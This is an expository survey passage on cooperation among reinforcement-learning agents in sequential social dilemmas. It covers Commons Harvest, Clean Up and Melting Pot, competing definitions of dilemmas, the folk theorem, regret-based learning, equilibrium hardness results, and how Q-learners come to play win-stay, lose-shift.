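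In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It took over a small territory and kept the others out, which let it harvest the apples there sustainably. The other agents depleted the rest of the map and earned less. When all agents could use the beam and the map had walls that made some areas easy to defend, the first agent to learn to guard an area could keep most of the rewards for a long time.

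Perolat and colleagues also drew a Schelling diagram comparing policies that use the beam with policies that do not. Late in training, an agent got a higher return by using the beam, no matter how many others used it, and the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The group's average return would have been highest if seven agents had not used it.

### Commons Harvest, Clean Up and Melting Pot

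Researchers still use this common-pool game, usually under the name Commons Harvest or Harvest. In the version that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, describe, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others hang within two cells of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait in steps |
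|---|---|---|
| **Three or more** | 0.025 | 40 |
| **Two** | 0.005 | 200 |
| **One** | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| **None** | 0 | It never grows back |

A player on its own has no reason to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the episode. When other players are present, it may have reason to take the apple before someone else does. Willis and colleagues tested the effect of group size by adding players one at a time during training. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but the supply collapsed in groups of five to seven. As in the forest example, the likely reason is that each player bears a smaller share of the damage as the group grows.

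Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a public-goods dilemma. Players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard, but apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Pollution builds up steadily, and anyone who cleans the river must leave the orchard while the others keep collecting. The cleaner loses collecting time immediately, but everyone shares the apples that grow later.

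Games with the same name can have different rules in different studies. In the original common-pool game, a hit from the beam only removes a player temporarily. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), a hit reduces the target's reward by 50 and the shooter's by 1. This makes punishment much more powerful, so results from the two versions may not be comparable.

Both games are part of Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo and colleagues released in 2021 with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Earlier studies mostly measured how agents behaved with the co-players they had trained with, whereas Melting Pot places them with unfamiliar ones. A scenario combines a substrate, which is the game's physical rules, with a background population of agents trained separately for it. The agents being tested may train on the substrate, but they don't meet the background population before the test.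 They may be in the minority or the majority. In a third kind of test, every player is a copy of the same policy.

One Melting Pot game uses the same payoffs as the running example but lets players cooperate partially. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when two of them interact, the proportion of each type they hold determines their payoffs. Suppose one player holds three "cooperate" tokens and one "defect" token, and the other holds only "defect" tokens. The first player earns 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and the other earns 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25.

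The tests revealed weaknesses that didn't show in training scores. In Stag Hunt, for example, some agents trained to maximise the group's reward did well with one another but scored close to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

Commons Harvest and Clean Up were still standard tests in 2025 and 2026, often in faster software. *SocialJax* (2025) runs nine social-dilemma games on graphics processors, which shortens long training runs. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden rules to the two games and changes them from one episode to the next. Players have to find out, for instance, which pairs of tools clean which kind of waste, and there are more than 57 million possible sets of tool rules. The players are language models, and none of the eight models tested kept the orchard alive for a full trial in teams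 of five copies of the same model.

In other recent work, language models write the players' programs. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) notes that if every player runs the same program, cooperation comes from optimising the group's behaviour and need not be an equilibrium among self-interested players. The game's rules are unchanged, but no player is free to defect on the others.

### Who decides what counts as cooperating

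The definition of a sequential social dilemma takes the two sets of policies as given, and researchers have chosen them in different ways. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues used policies from mild and harsh settings. Hughes and colleagues changed the games themselves, creating cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking apples where few remained, and defectors in Clean Up by taking away some agents' ability to clean. Guo and colleagues told copies of one language model to care either about the whole group or only about their own score.

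These choices can affect the result. Guo and colleagues found both greed and fear in their version of Commons Harvest, but only greed in their version of Clean Up. Apples grow in Clean Up only if someone cleans, so a lone cooperator earned more than each player did when everyone defected. This makes the game more like Chicken than a prisoner's dilemma. The finding is based on one model and three runs for each mix of players, and it may not hold for other versions. In Willis and colleagues' version, at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution.

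Poor results after training do not prove that a game is a dilemma either. In Externality Mushrooms, another Melting Pot game, a red mushroom gives 1 to the player who eats it, while a green one gives 2 split among all five players. Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish player does better by eating green, because each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow, and the player then benefits when others eat the green ones. Agents that trained with all five players from the start ate almost only red mushrooms. They earned little because they had failed to learn what was in their own interest, not because their interests conflicted.

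Some definitions avoid labelling behaviour by hand. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) defines cooperative policies as those that maximise the players' total return, and a game as a dilemma if no such policies form an equilibrium. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses the price of anarchy, which is the highest possible total return divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium, and counts any game where this ratio is above 1 as a dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total is 6 if both players cooperate and 2 if both defect, so the ratio is 3.

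Duque and colleagues applied this measure to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk that its designers had presented as a social dilemma. At the default settings, they estimated a value close to 1. Making investors care almost only about companies' environmental and social records did not change the outcome. The simulation became a dilemma when the researchers made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective, so that there was something to gain from cooperating.

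The definitions classify even some simple games differently. The table below adds a coordination game in which both players earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Choosing A counts as cooperating. Willis and colleagues' definition requires, among other things, that the group's total payoff rises whenever a player switches to cooperating.

| Definition | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coordination game |
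|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four inequalities** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Each cooperator raises the total** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **No total-maximising policies form an equilibrium** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Price of anarchy above 1** | Yes (3) | Yes (1.5) | Yes (4) | Yes (3) |

The coordination game is fully cooperative, but it satisfies the four inequalities because a player who expects the other to choose B does better by choosing B too. It also has a high price of anarchy, because the players can get stuck in a poor equilibrium. Both definitions therefore include some coordination failures as social dilemmas.

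If cooperation is defined as maximizing total return, rescaling one player's rewards can change what counts as cooperating, because it can change which outcome has the highest total. If one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were ten times as large, mutual cooperation would give a total of 33, but that player could raise the total to 40 by defecting while the other cooperates. The "cooperative" outcome would then be for one player to exploit the other. The four inequalities avoid this problem because they only compare payoffs belonging to the same player, but someone still has to specify which policies count as cooperating.

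## Which outcomes are stable when everyone maximises their own reward

Since mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it is tempting to conclude that self-interested agents must defect whenever they face such a game. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Each agent picks the policy that gives it the highest return.
2. In any round, defecting earns more than cooperating, whatever the co-player does in that round.
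3. Nothing the agent does changes what the co-player does.
4. The first three premises are equally true of the co-player.

By premises 2 and 3, an agent gets the highest return by defecting in every round, so it defects, and so does the co-player. All four premises are true in a single round, because the players move at the same time and never meet again. Premise 3 can fail if they meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds. They still move simultaneously within each round, but a defection now can change what the co-player does later. The agents can then cooperate and remain just as self-interested, since premise 1 still holds.

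### Permanent retaliation

The simplest policy that makes later moves depend on earlier ones is grim trigger. It cooperates until either player defects, and then defects forever. Suppose both players follow it in the running example, and one of them considers defecting now:

- continuing to cooperate returns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)
- defecting returns 4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ / (1 − γ)

Defecting gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. The discounted total of those losses is 2γ / (1 − γ), so cooperating is at least as good when this total is at least 1, which means γ ≥ 1/3. At γ = 0.2, for example, cooperating returns 3.75 and defecting returns 4.25, so the player defects.

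No other threat can sustain steady cooperation at a lower γ, because a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting, which makes permanent defection the worst punishment available. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs in which the threshold is 1/2. When γ is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round, but many others appear as soon as γ reaches 1/2.

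A threat also has to be credible, meaning that the players would have reason to carry it out. Grim trigger is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither player gains by relenting alone. Game theorists call a set of policies subgame perfect if it is an equilibrium from every possible history onwards, including histories the policies would never produce. Milder punishments can also be credible, but require more patience. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a defection leads to one round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. The defector gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round only, so γ must be at least 1/2.

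### The folk theorem

Retaliation can support far more than steady cooperation. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, and so they named the result the folk theorem. It uses two conditions on the average payoffs that the players might receive:

- The payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by some mixture of joint moves over time.
- They are individually rational if each player gets more than its minimax value. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1.

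According to the theorem, any feasible and individually rational payoffs are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if the players are patient enough. The proof generalises grim trigger. The players follow a sequence of moves that produces the chosen payoffs. If one of them deviates, the others hold that player to its minimax value forever, so a patient player loses more from the punishment than it gains by deviating.

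This version doesn't require threats to be credible, even though punishing may hurt the punisher more than the offender. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided the problem by having players return to an equilibrium of the single-round game after anyone deviates. That threat is credible, but it only supports payoffs that are higher for every player than those of the single-round equilibrium.

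Fudenberg and Maskin showed that patient players can also sustain most of the remaining payoffs. With two players, if either departs from the original sequence, each holds the other to its minimax value for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the sequence. If either departs from the punishment, the punishment starts again. In the Chicken game from the previous section, the minimax value is 1, while the equilibria of a single round give the players 4 and 1, 1 and 4, or 2 each. Friedman's method therefore cannot sustain an average of 1.5 each, but Fudenberg and Maskin's can if the players are patient.

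With three or more players, the punishers may need a reward for carrying out the punishment, which is possible only if the players' payoffs can vary separately. Fudenberg and Maskin give a counterexample in which three players each earn 1 if all of them choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions from each other, but then they also earn 0, and any reward for them rewards the third player too. No subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average payoff below 1/4.

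### The equilibrium selection problem

The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but it also covers outcomes that few people would call cooperative. Suppose one player always cooperates while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting, and both threaten to defect forever after any departure from this pattern. They average 1.5 and 3.5 per round, respectively. With γ = 0.9, the exploited player's return, counted from a round in which the other defects, is about 14.2 if it keeps cooperating and 10 if it defects. Its best reply is therefore to keep cooperating. More patient players could sustain a split that leaves one of them averaging barely more than 1 per round.

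Always defecting is also an equilibrium at every γ, since an agent that cooperates with a constant defector loses 1 each time and gains nothing in return. Bertrand and colleagues point out that always defecting, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift can all be subgame perfect in the same repeated game. The payoffs and the discount factor are therefore not enough to predict what the players will do, which is known as the equilibrium selection problem.

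Having more than one equilibrium is a practical problem for agents as well as for theorists. Suppose one agent settles on grim trigger and the other on always defecting. Each policy is part of some equilibrium, but the two together do not form one. With γ = 0.9, the defector could more than double its return by cooperating, and the grim-trigger player would gain 1 by defecting from the start. Some algorithms include a way to choose an equilibrium. Nash Q-learning replaces the maximum in the usual Q-learning update with the agent's value at a Nash equilibrium of the next state's game. According to Yang and Wang, it provably converges if that equilibrium is unique, and otherwise relies on hand-written rules, such as having all players choose the first equilibrium on a list. Ordinary independent learners have no such rule, so which equilibrium they reach, if any, depends on how they learn.

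### When both players know the last round

The folk theorem assumes that the game has no known end. Suppose both players know there will be exactly ten rounds. In round ten, neither can retaliate later, so both defect. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens, so they have no reason to cooperate now. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection throughout. The result is the same for a thousand rounds.

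Discounting avoids this result if we read γ as the probability that another round follows. The game will almost certainly end, but no round is certain to be the last, so the induction has no known final round to start from.

In some games, players can cooperate even when they know which round is the last. The argument that a known end destroys cooperation relies on the single round having only one equilibrium, which leaves the players with nothing to threaten in the last round. Chicken has several equilibria. Suppose two drivers play it three times and count all rounds equally. They agree to both swerve in round one, then take turns driving on while the other swerves, so each earns 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. If a driver breaks the agreement in round one, the other drives on in both remaining rounds while the offender swerves and earns only 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The threat is credible because every outcome planned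 for the last two rounds is an equilibrium of a single round.

People do not always follow backward induction either. The encyclopedia entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes informal experiments by Howard Raiffa, apparently reported in 1951, in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as the argument implies.

One explanation is that each player has a slight doubt about the other. Suppose each thinks there is a 1% chance that its co-player will follow grim trigger regardless of its own interest. With n rounds left and no discounting, we can use Fudenberg and Maskin's method to compare two options:

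- Defecting now earns at most 4, followed by 1 in each remaining round, for a total of n + 3.
- Following grim trigger earns 3n if the co-player is committed to it. If not, the worst case is 0 now and 1 in each remaining round, for a total of n − 1.

Following grim trigger has an expected payoff of at least 0.01 × 3n + 0.99 × (n − 1), which exceeds n + 3 once n is 200 or more. A game of 1,000 rounds therefore has an equilibrium in which ordinary self-interested players cooperate for at least the first 800. However, Fudenberg and Maskin also show that the result depends on how the players suspect a committed type would behave. Different behaviour by that type can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows in a two-player game, so the selection problem remains.

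### Learning without regret

An equilibrium is a set of policies that the agents would have no reason to leave, but they still have to find it. Much of the theory of learning in games measures a learner by its regret. External regret compares what the learner earned with what the best single action would have earned against the moves that the co-player actually made. If a(t) and b(t) are the two players' moves in round t and u is the learner's payoff, its external regret after T rounds is

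max over a of [ u(a, b(1)) + … + u(a, b(T)) ] − [ u(a(1), b(1)) + … + u(a(T), b(T)) ]

A learner has "no external regret" if this amount, divided by T, shrinks to zero or below as T grows. Several simple algorithms achieve this against any sequence of moves. The multiplicative weights algorithm, for example, keeps a weight for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it increases the relative weights of actions that would have earned more.

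If all players learn in this way, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The definition uses a mediator, who draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player its part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying after hearing its recommendation. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring the mediator and committing to one action in advance. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

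A traffic light at a junction works like such a mediator. In Chicken, a fair coin could decide which driver gets a green light and which gets a red. Each driver does best by obeying the light if the other obeys, and earns 2.5 on average. If the drivers instead randomise independently at the mixed equilibrium, they sometimes crash, and earn only 2 each on average.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, correlation does not help. The proof takes only a few lines:

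1. Suppose a distribution recommends cooperating to an agent with probability c.
2. If the agent commits to defecting instead, it gains exactly 1 whenever the recommendation was to cooperate, whatever the co-player does. Otherwise nothing changes.
3. Its average gain from ignoring the mediator is therefore c.
4. In a coarse correlated equilibrium this gain cannot be positive, so c = 0.
5. The same is true of the co-player, so both always defect.

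This means a learner's external regret for not having always defected equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. For a learner without external regret, the share of rounds in which it cooperates must therefore approach zero.

### Counting the co-player's reaction

The proof treats each round's move as the whole choice and holds the co-player's moves fixed. External regret, the measure of success used here, therefore relies on premise 3 of the argument for defection. Suppose two players use tit-for-tat, the copying policy from the earlier examples. Over 1,000 rounds, each earns 3,000. Constant defection against the same 1,000 cooperative moves would have earned 4,000, so each player has an external regret of 1,000. But a tit-for-tat player would have retaliated after the first round, so a constant defector would have earned only 4 + 999 = 1,003.

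Policy regret corrects the comparison by using the reward a fixed action would have earned if the learner had played it from the start and the co-player had reacted. In this example, constant defection would have earned 1,003, while cooperation earned 3,000. The regret relative to constant defection is therefore 1,003 − 3,000 = −1,997, so neither player has reason to regret cooperating.

Minimising external regret can conflict with minimising policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs an environment where the reward depends on the learner's previous two actions. If they were the same, repeating that action gives a reward of 1/2 and switching gives 1. If they differed, any action gives 0. Repeating one action forever is the best policy, but its external regret grows by 1/2 per round because switching would have given a higher reward each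 time. Any learner that avoids external regret in this environment must receive almost no reward.

The conflict disappears if both players use stable algorithms without external regret, where "stable" means that a few recent moves hardly change what the algorithm does next. Arora and colleagues proved that such players have no policy regret either. Since each player barely reacts to the other, neither has much reason to consider reactions, and both can defect without having either kind of regret. More generally, players without policy regret approach a set of outcomes called policy equilibria, which includes all coarse correlated equilibria and some others. Taking reactions into account therefore allows cooperation but doesn't require it, much as in the folk theorem.

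Policy regret still compares the learner only with fixed actions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the learner with policies that respond to the history of play and may change over time. Two tit-for-tat players also have no regret by this measure. If all players can keep this regret low, they can learn certain subgame perfect equilibria of the repeated game. In the paper's experiments, this led to more cooperative play in games such as Stag Hunt.

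However, no learner can keep this regret low against every co-player. Against grim trigger, for example, a learner that defects once to explore earns 2 less in every later round than if it had kept cooperating, and nothing it learns afterwards can undo the loss. Liu and colleagues therefore have to limit how strongly the players' choices depend on the distant past and how much the policies used for comparison can change. One of their algorithms also assumes that the co-players change their policies slowly.

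### Why no simple rule always finds a Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium is a stricter condition than coarse correlated equilibrium, and it is harder for learning rules to guarantee. A learning rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts its policy using its own payoffs and everyone's current policies, but not the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no smooth uncoupled rule of this kind is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have exactly one.

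One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 scores by choosing differently from player 2, player 2 by choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 by choosing differently from player 1. At the only equilibrium, all of them choose each action with probability 1/2. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Player 1's equilibrium probability is the one that leaves player 3 indifferent between its actions, so it depends on player 3's payoffs.
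2. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, player 1's equilibrium probability might be 0.51, with the other two still at 1/2. A rule that converges would have to leave player 1 at rest there.
3. An uncoupled player 1 cannot tell the two games apart, so it must also stay at rest at 0.51 in the original game.
4. Nothing therefore pulls player 1 directly back to 1/2, and the same is true of the other players. The equilibrium is then unstable, because some small disturbances grow.

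The theorem does not apply to every game or every learner. Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in general. They can also reach Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and in games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions, such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one.

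In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) studied continuous, deterministic learning rules that depend only on the players' current policies. They proved that in some games, every such rule has starting points that do not lead to an equilibrium in the sense the theorem requires, even if the rule uses everyone's payoffs. Their main example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The result extends to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than about 0.09 by changing only their own policy when payoffs range from 0 to 1. It does not cover learners that use randomness or memory.

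*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows how much depends on the required sense of convergence, which is demanding. The main example relies on exact coincidences among the payoffs, which almost all games lack. For games without such coincidences, a trivial rule converges from every starting point by choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it, but the players must already know where that equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule that always converges must have steps that are hard to compute, unless finding Nash equilibria is easy. They proved versions of this for particular kinds of rule, but the general conjecture is still open.

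Finding a Nash equilibrium is probably hard in the worst case, even in a two-player game with a single round. The problem is as hard as any in a class called PPAD, where a solution always exists but no known polynomial-time method finds one in every case. If, as most researchers believe, some PPAD problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, then no learning rule can always reach an equilibrium in polynomially many steps that are each quick to compute, because simulating the learners would solve every problem in the class. Particular games can still be easy. For example, always defecting is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that requires no search, so the difficulty in that game is reaching a better one.

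### Hardness in Markov games

In a game with a single state, coarse correlated equilibria avoid this obstacle because linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds them efficiently. Finding them is harder in Markov games. The usual policy in reinforcement learning is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Earlier researchers had shown that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players. Their proofs used games in which different players control different states, where the problem reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium.

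*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) removed that feature. In its games, both players affect the rewards, but only one determines the next state. For example, a factory might control how polluted a river becomes, while its profits and those of a fishery depend on what both do. The problem remains PPAD-hard even with two actions per player and any fixed γ of at least 1/16 and below 1. For a fixed level of accuracy, the proof is unconditional if no player may gain by deviating, from any starting state. If that condition only has to hold on average over starting states, the proof relies on a further conjecture.

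More flexible policies make the problem easier. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) surveys results showing that a decentralised algorithm can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if the policies may also depend on the time step. For games where one player controls the state, Farina and colleagues point out that the players can instead draw a random number together at the start and use it to select a stationary policy for each of them. No-regret learning then finds an equilibrium efficiently, but the players need a shared source of randomness to play it, which strictly independent learners do not have.

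## When independent learners come to cooperate in repeated games

The folk theorem shows that patient agents can cooperate in an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but defecting forever is also an equilibrium. Whether independent learners end up cooperating or defecting depends on what they remember, their initial value estimates and how much they explore.

Early experiments were discouraging. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), Sandholm and Crites had Q-learners play against tit-for-tat and against each other. The Q-learners all learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which never changes its rule, but had more trouble against other learners, whose policies kept changing and had no built-in tendency to cooperate. The agents that did best had a longer record of past moves, kept their values in a table instead of a recurrent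 neural network, and explored for longer. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (2006), Waltman and Kaymak report that agents with no record of past moves always learned to defect in one early experiment.

An agent with no record of past play cannot retaliate, so its co-player can defect without being punished later. Remembering a single round is enough to make retaliation possible.

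### Where learning can come to rest

A Q-learner with one round of memory has eight entries in its table, two for each of the four possible last rounds. A policy is a resting point if the returns it produces favour the actions it already takes. Bertrand and colleagues list three resting points for the repeated prisoner's dilemma when both players use the same policy: always defecting, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift.

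For win-stay, lose-shift, we can work out the table by hand. With γ = 0.9 and a co-player that also uses this policy, the returns are:

| Last round | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| **Both made the same move** | 30 | 29.2 |
| **They made different moves** | 25.2 | 28 |

If both players made the same move in the last round, the co-player will cooperate. If the agent cooperates too, it earns 3 in every round, which is worth 30. If it defects, it earns 4 now, 1 in the next round, when both defect, and 3 in every later round. If the players made different moves in the last round, the co-player will defect, so the agent does best to defect too and cooperate again one round later.

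In the top row, cooperating is better only if the agent is patient enough, which in the running example again means γ > 1/2. For other payoffs, the condition is γ > (T − R) / (R − P). The numerator is the gain from defecting, and the denominator is the loss in the round of mutual defection that follows.

Tit-for-tat fails this kind of check. Suppose both players use it and have just defected. If the agent follows tit-for-tat, both players defect forever and its return is 10. If it cooperates once and then goes back to tit-for-tat, the players take turns exploiting each other and its return is about 18.9. The agent would therefore learn to cooperate after mutual defection, where tit-for-tat would defect.

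A tit-for-tat player responds only to the agent's latest move, so cooperating now costs the agent 1 and earns it 3 more in the next round, whatever happened in the previous round. The agent should therefore cooperate in all four states if γ is above 1/3 and defect in all four if γ is below 1/3. Tit-for-tat requires cooperating in two states and defecting in the other two, so no value of γ makes all its moves strictly best. A patient learner that faces tit-for-tat becomes an unconditional cooperator, and a co-player that is still learning can then exploit it.

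### The path from defection to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. The proof uses self-play, in which the same Q-table chooses both players' moves. At the start, the table favours defecting in every state, but some of its entries are optimistic. Suppose that the players have just defected, never explore, and use γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of α = 0.1. The entries that matter could start as follows:

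| Last round | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| **Both defected** | 15 | 20 |
| **Both cooperated** | 25 | 28 |

Learning then goes through three phases:

1. **Always defect.** Both players defect and earn 1 per round. Permanent mutual defection is worth only 10, so the entry of 20 starts to fall, first to 19.9. After 69 rounds it is below 15, and the table favours cooperating after mutual defection.
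2. **Lose-shift.** Both players now cooperate and earn 3. The table still favours defecting after mutual cooperation (28 against 25), so they defect in the next round, then cooperate again, and so on. Each time they defect after cooperating, they earn 1 and the entry of 28 falls. After three such defections it is about 24.9.
3. **Win-stay, lose-shift.** Cooperating now has the higher entry after mutual cooperation too, so the players continue to cooperate. Its entry rises from 25 towards 30, the true value of permanent cooperation, and the policy stops changing.

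The starting values must lie within certain limits. If the entry for cooperating after mutual defection began below 10, the first phase would never end. The second phase ends only if the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation is above about 19.5, which is the value of alternating forever, counted from a round of mutual defection. That entry must also start below 30 so that it rises in the third phase. In the simulations, players did not reach win-stay, lose-shift when the starting values broke any of the theorem's conditions.

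### Self-play and starting values

Self-play makes the first switch to cooperation much easier because both players switch in the same round. With separate tables, one player might switch first, earn 0 and lower its estimate for cooperating. Without exploration, self-play also means that the players always make the same move, so they never learn what happens after their moves differ. They would defect after such a round, and this threat makes cooperation stable, but it comes only from the values in the starting table and is never tested.

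Bertrand and colleagues also prove a version of the result with exploration, in which the players sometimes make different moves. If learning and exploration rates are low enough, the players very probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or plain lose-shift. Lose-shift is only half cooperative, since two players using it alternate between payoffs of 3 and 1 and average 2 per round. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, cooperation was more likely at lower learning and exploration rates, and it never appeared when agents took the lower-valued action 20% of the time. These simulations used γ = 0.6 and payoffs for which win-stay, lose-shift needs a γ of only 1/8, so the temptation to defect was much weaker than in the running example.

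The proof assumes self-play, but cooperation does not seem to depend on it. Bertrand and colleagues point to simulations in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, where separate learners kept moving between policies but mostly played win-stay, lose-shift. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that two agents with strong memory and enough concern for the future both behaved much like win-stay, lose-shift players. With weaker memory or less concern for the future, they began to tolerate each other's defections, and eventually both always defected.

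Ordinary early exploration can produce the optimistic starting values. Suppose an agent first trains against a co-player that moves at random. Defecting earns 2.5 per round on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so with γ = 0.9 the entries settle at 25 for defecting and 24 for cooperating in every state. Both are far above 10, the value of defecting against a constant defector, because the random co-player cooperates half the time. These values do not meet all the theorem's conditions, but updates that start from them still lead to win-stay, lose-shift in the running example.

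Bertrand and colleagues prepared a deep Q-network in this way, training it for 500 iterations against a random player. It then played against itself, exploring less over time, and reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations. By contrast, players who don't explore can get stuck defecting if their Q-tables start at zero. Once they defect, the entry for defecting rises towards 10 while the entry for cooperating stays at 0.

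### A general test for stable cooperation

The check on win-stay, lose-shift also works for other games and policies. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, turn it into a general test:

1. Choose a policy profile, which prescribes one action for each agent in each situation it can observe.
2. For each agent and situation, calculate the return from taking each possible action once and then following the profile, while all the others follow it throughout.
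3. The profile is stable if the prescribed action is strictly best in every case.

A profile is stable if agents whose estimates are slightly off return to it as they learn. Small errors do not change which action has the highest estimate, so the agents' behaviour stays the same. Each agent then faces a fixed environment, in which its estimates move towards the correct values. The test applies to Q-learning with rare exploration and to a form of actor-critic learning. It does not show whether agents that start elsewhere will reach a stable profile. The profile in which all agents always defect also passes the test.

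Geng and colleagues use donation games, in which a player who cooperates loses c and the co-player gains b. When exploration is very rare, grim trigger is stable for γ > c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift is stable for γ > c/(b − c). The running example is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff, so these conditions match the earlier thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2.

More exploration makes cooperation harder to sustain. If agents choose at random 10% of the time, win-stay, lose-shift is stable only when γ is above 0.65. At 20%, γ must be above 0.89, and when exploration exceeds about 23%, no γ is high enough. Grim trigger can also fail because γ is too high. At 10% exploration, it is stable only for γ between 0.39 and 0.97. During punishment, the co-player may cooperate by accident, and if the agent cooperates in the same round, both start cooperating again. A very patient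 agent therefore has reason to keep trying to cooperate when grim trigger requires it to defect.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022), a simulation study of Q-learners with one round of memory, requires this kind of recovery in its definition of a cooperative pair, and also requires that neither player be repeatedly exploited. Two win-stay, lose-shift players meet both requirements, while two grim-trigger players fail the first.

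In simulations by Geng and colleagues with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, agents that started out always defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift. In another setup, agents in a population used actor-critic learning to choose among 100 whole policies instead of single moves. The most common policy was first close to always defecting, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a generous version of it that forgives about a quarter of defections. After that, the population cycled among several policies while nearly always cooperating.

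### Reputation, changing environments and groups

Agents can also learn to cooperate when something other than the co-player's memory lowers a defector's later reward. In each row below, an agent defects once and then returns to the cooperative policy. The profile is stable if the loss in the next round exceeds the immediate gain.

| What responds to a defection | Gain now | Expected loss next round | Stable if |
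|---|---|---|---|
| **The same co-player (win-stay, lose-shift)** | 1 | 2γ | γ > 1/2 |
| **A new co-player who sees the agent's reputation with probability q** | 1 | 3γq | γq > 1/3 |
| **An environment where the benefit b drops from 3 to 1.5** | 1 | 1.5γ | γ > 2/3 |
| **A shared environment used by a group of four** | 0.3 | 0.4γ | γ > 3/4 |

In the reputation model, agents meet random partners from a large population. An agent gains a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting. It cooperates with a partner unless it sees that the partner has a bad reputation. With γ = 0.9, this strategy is stable if agents see a partner's reputation more than 37% of the time.

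This result assumes, for simplicity, that agents always defect against a bad partner and learn only how to treat a good one. Under the simple reputation rule, an agent that punishes a bad partner also gets a bad reputation, which could discourage punishment if agents had a choice. Geng and colleagues also tested the "leading eight", a set of more detailed rules that treat such punishment as justified. If agents nearly always see reputations, cooperation is stable under all eight when γ > c/b, which is 1/3 in the running example.

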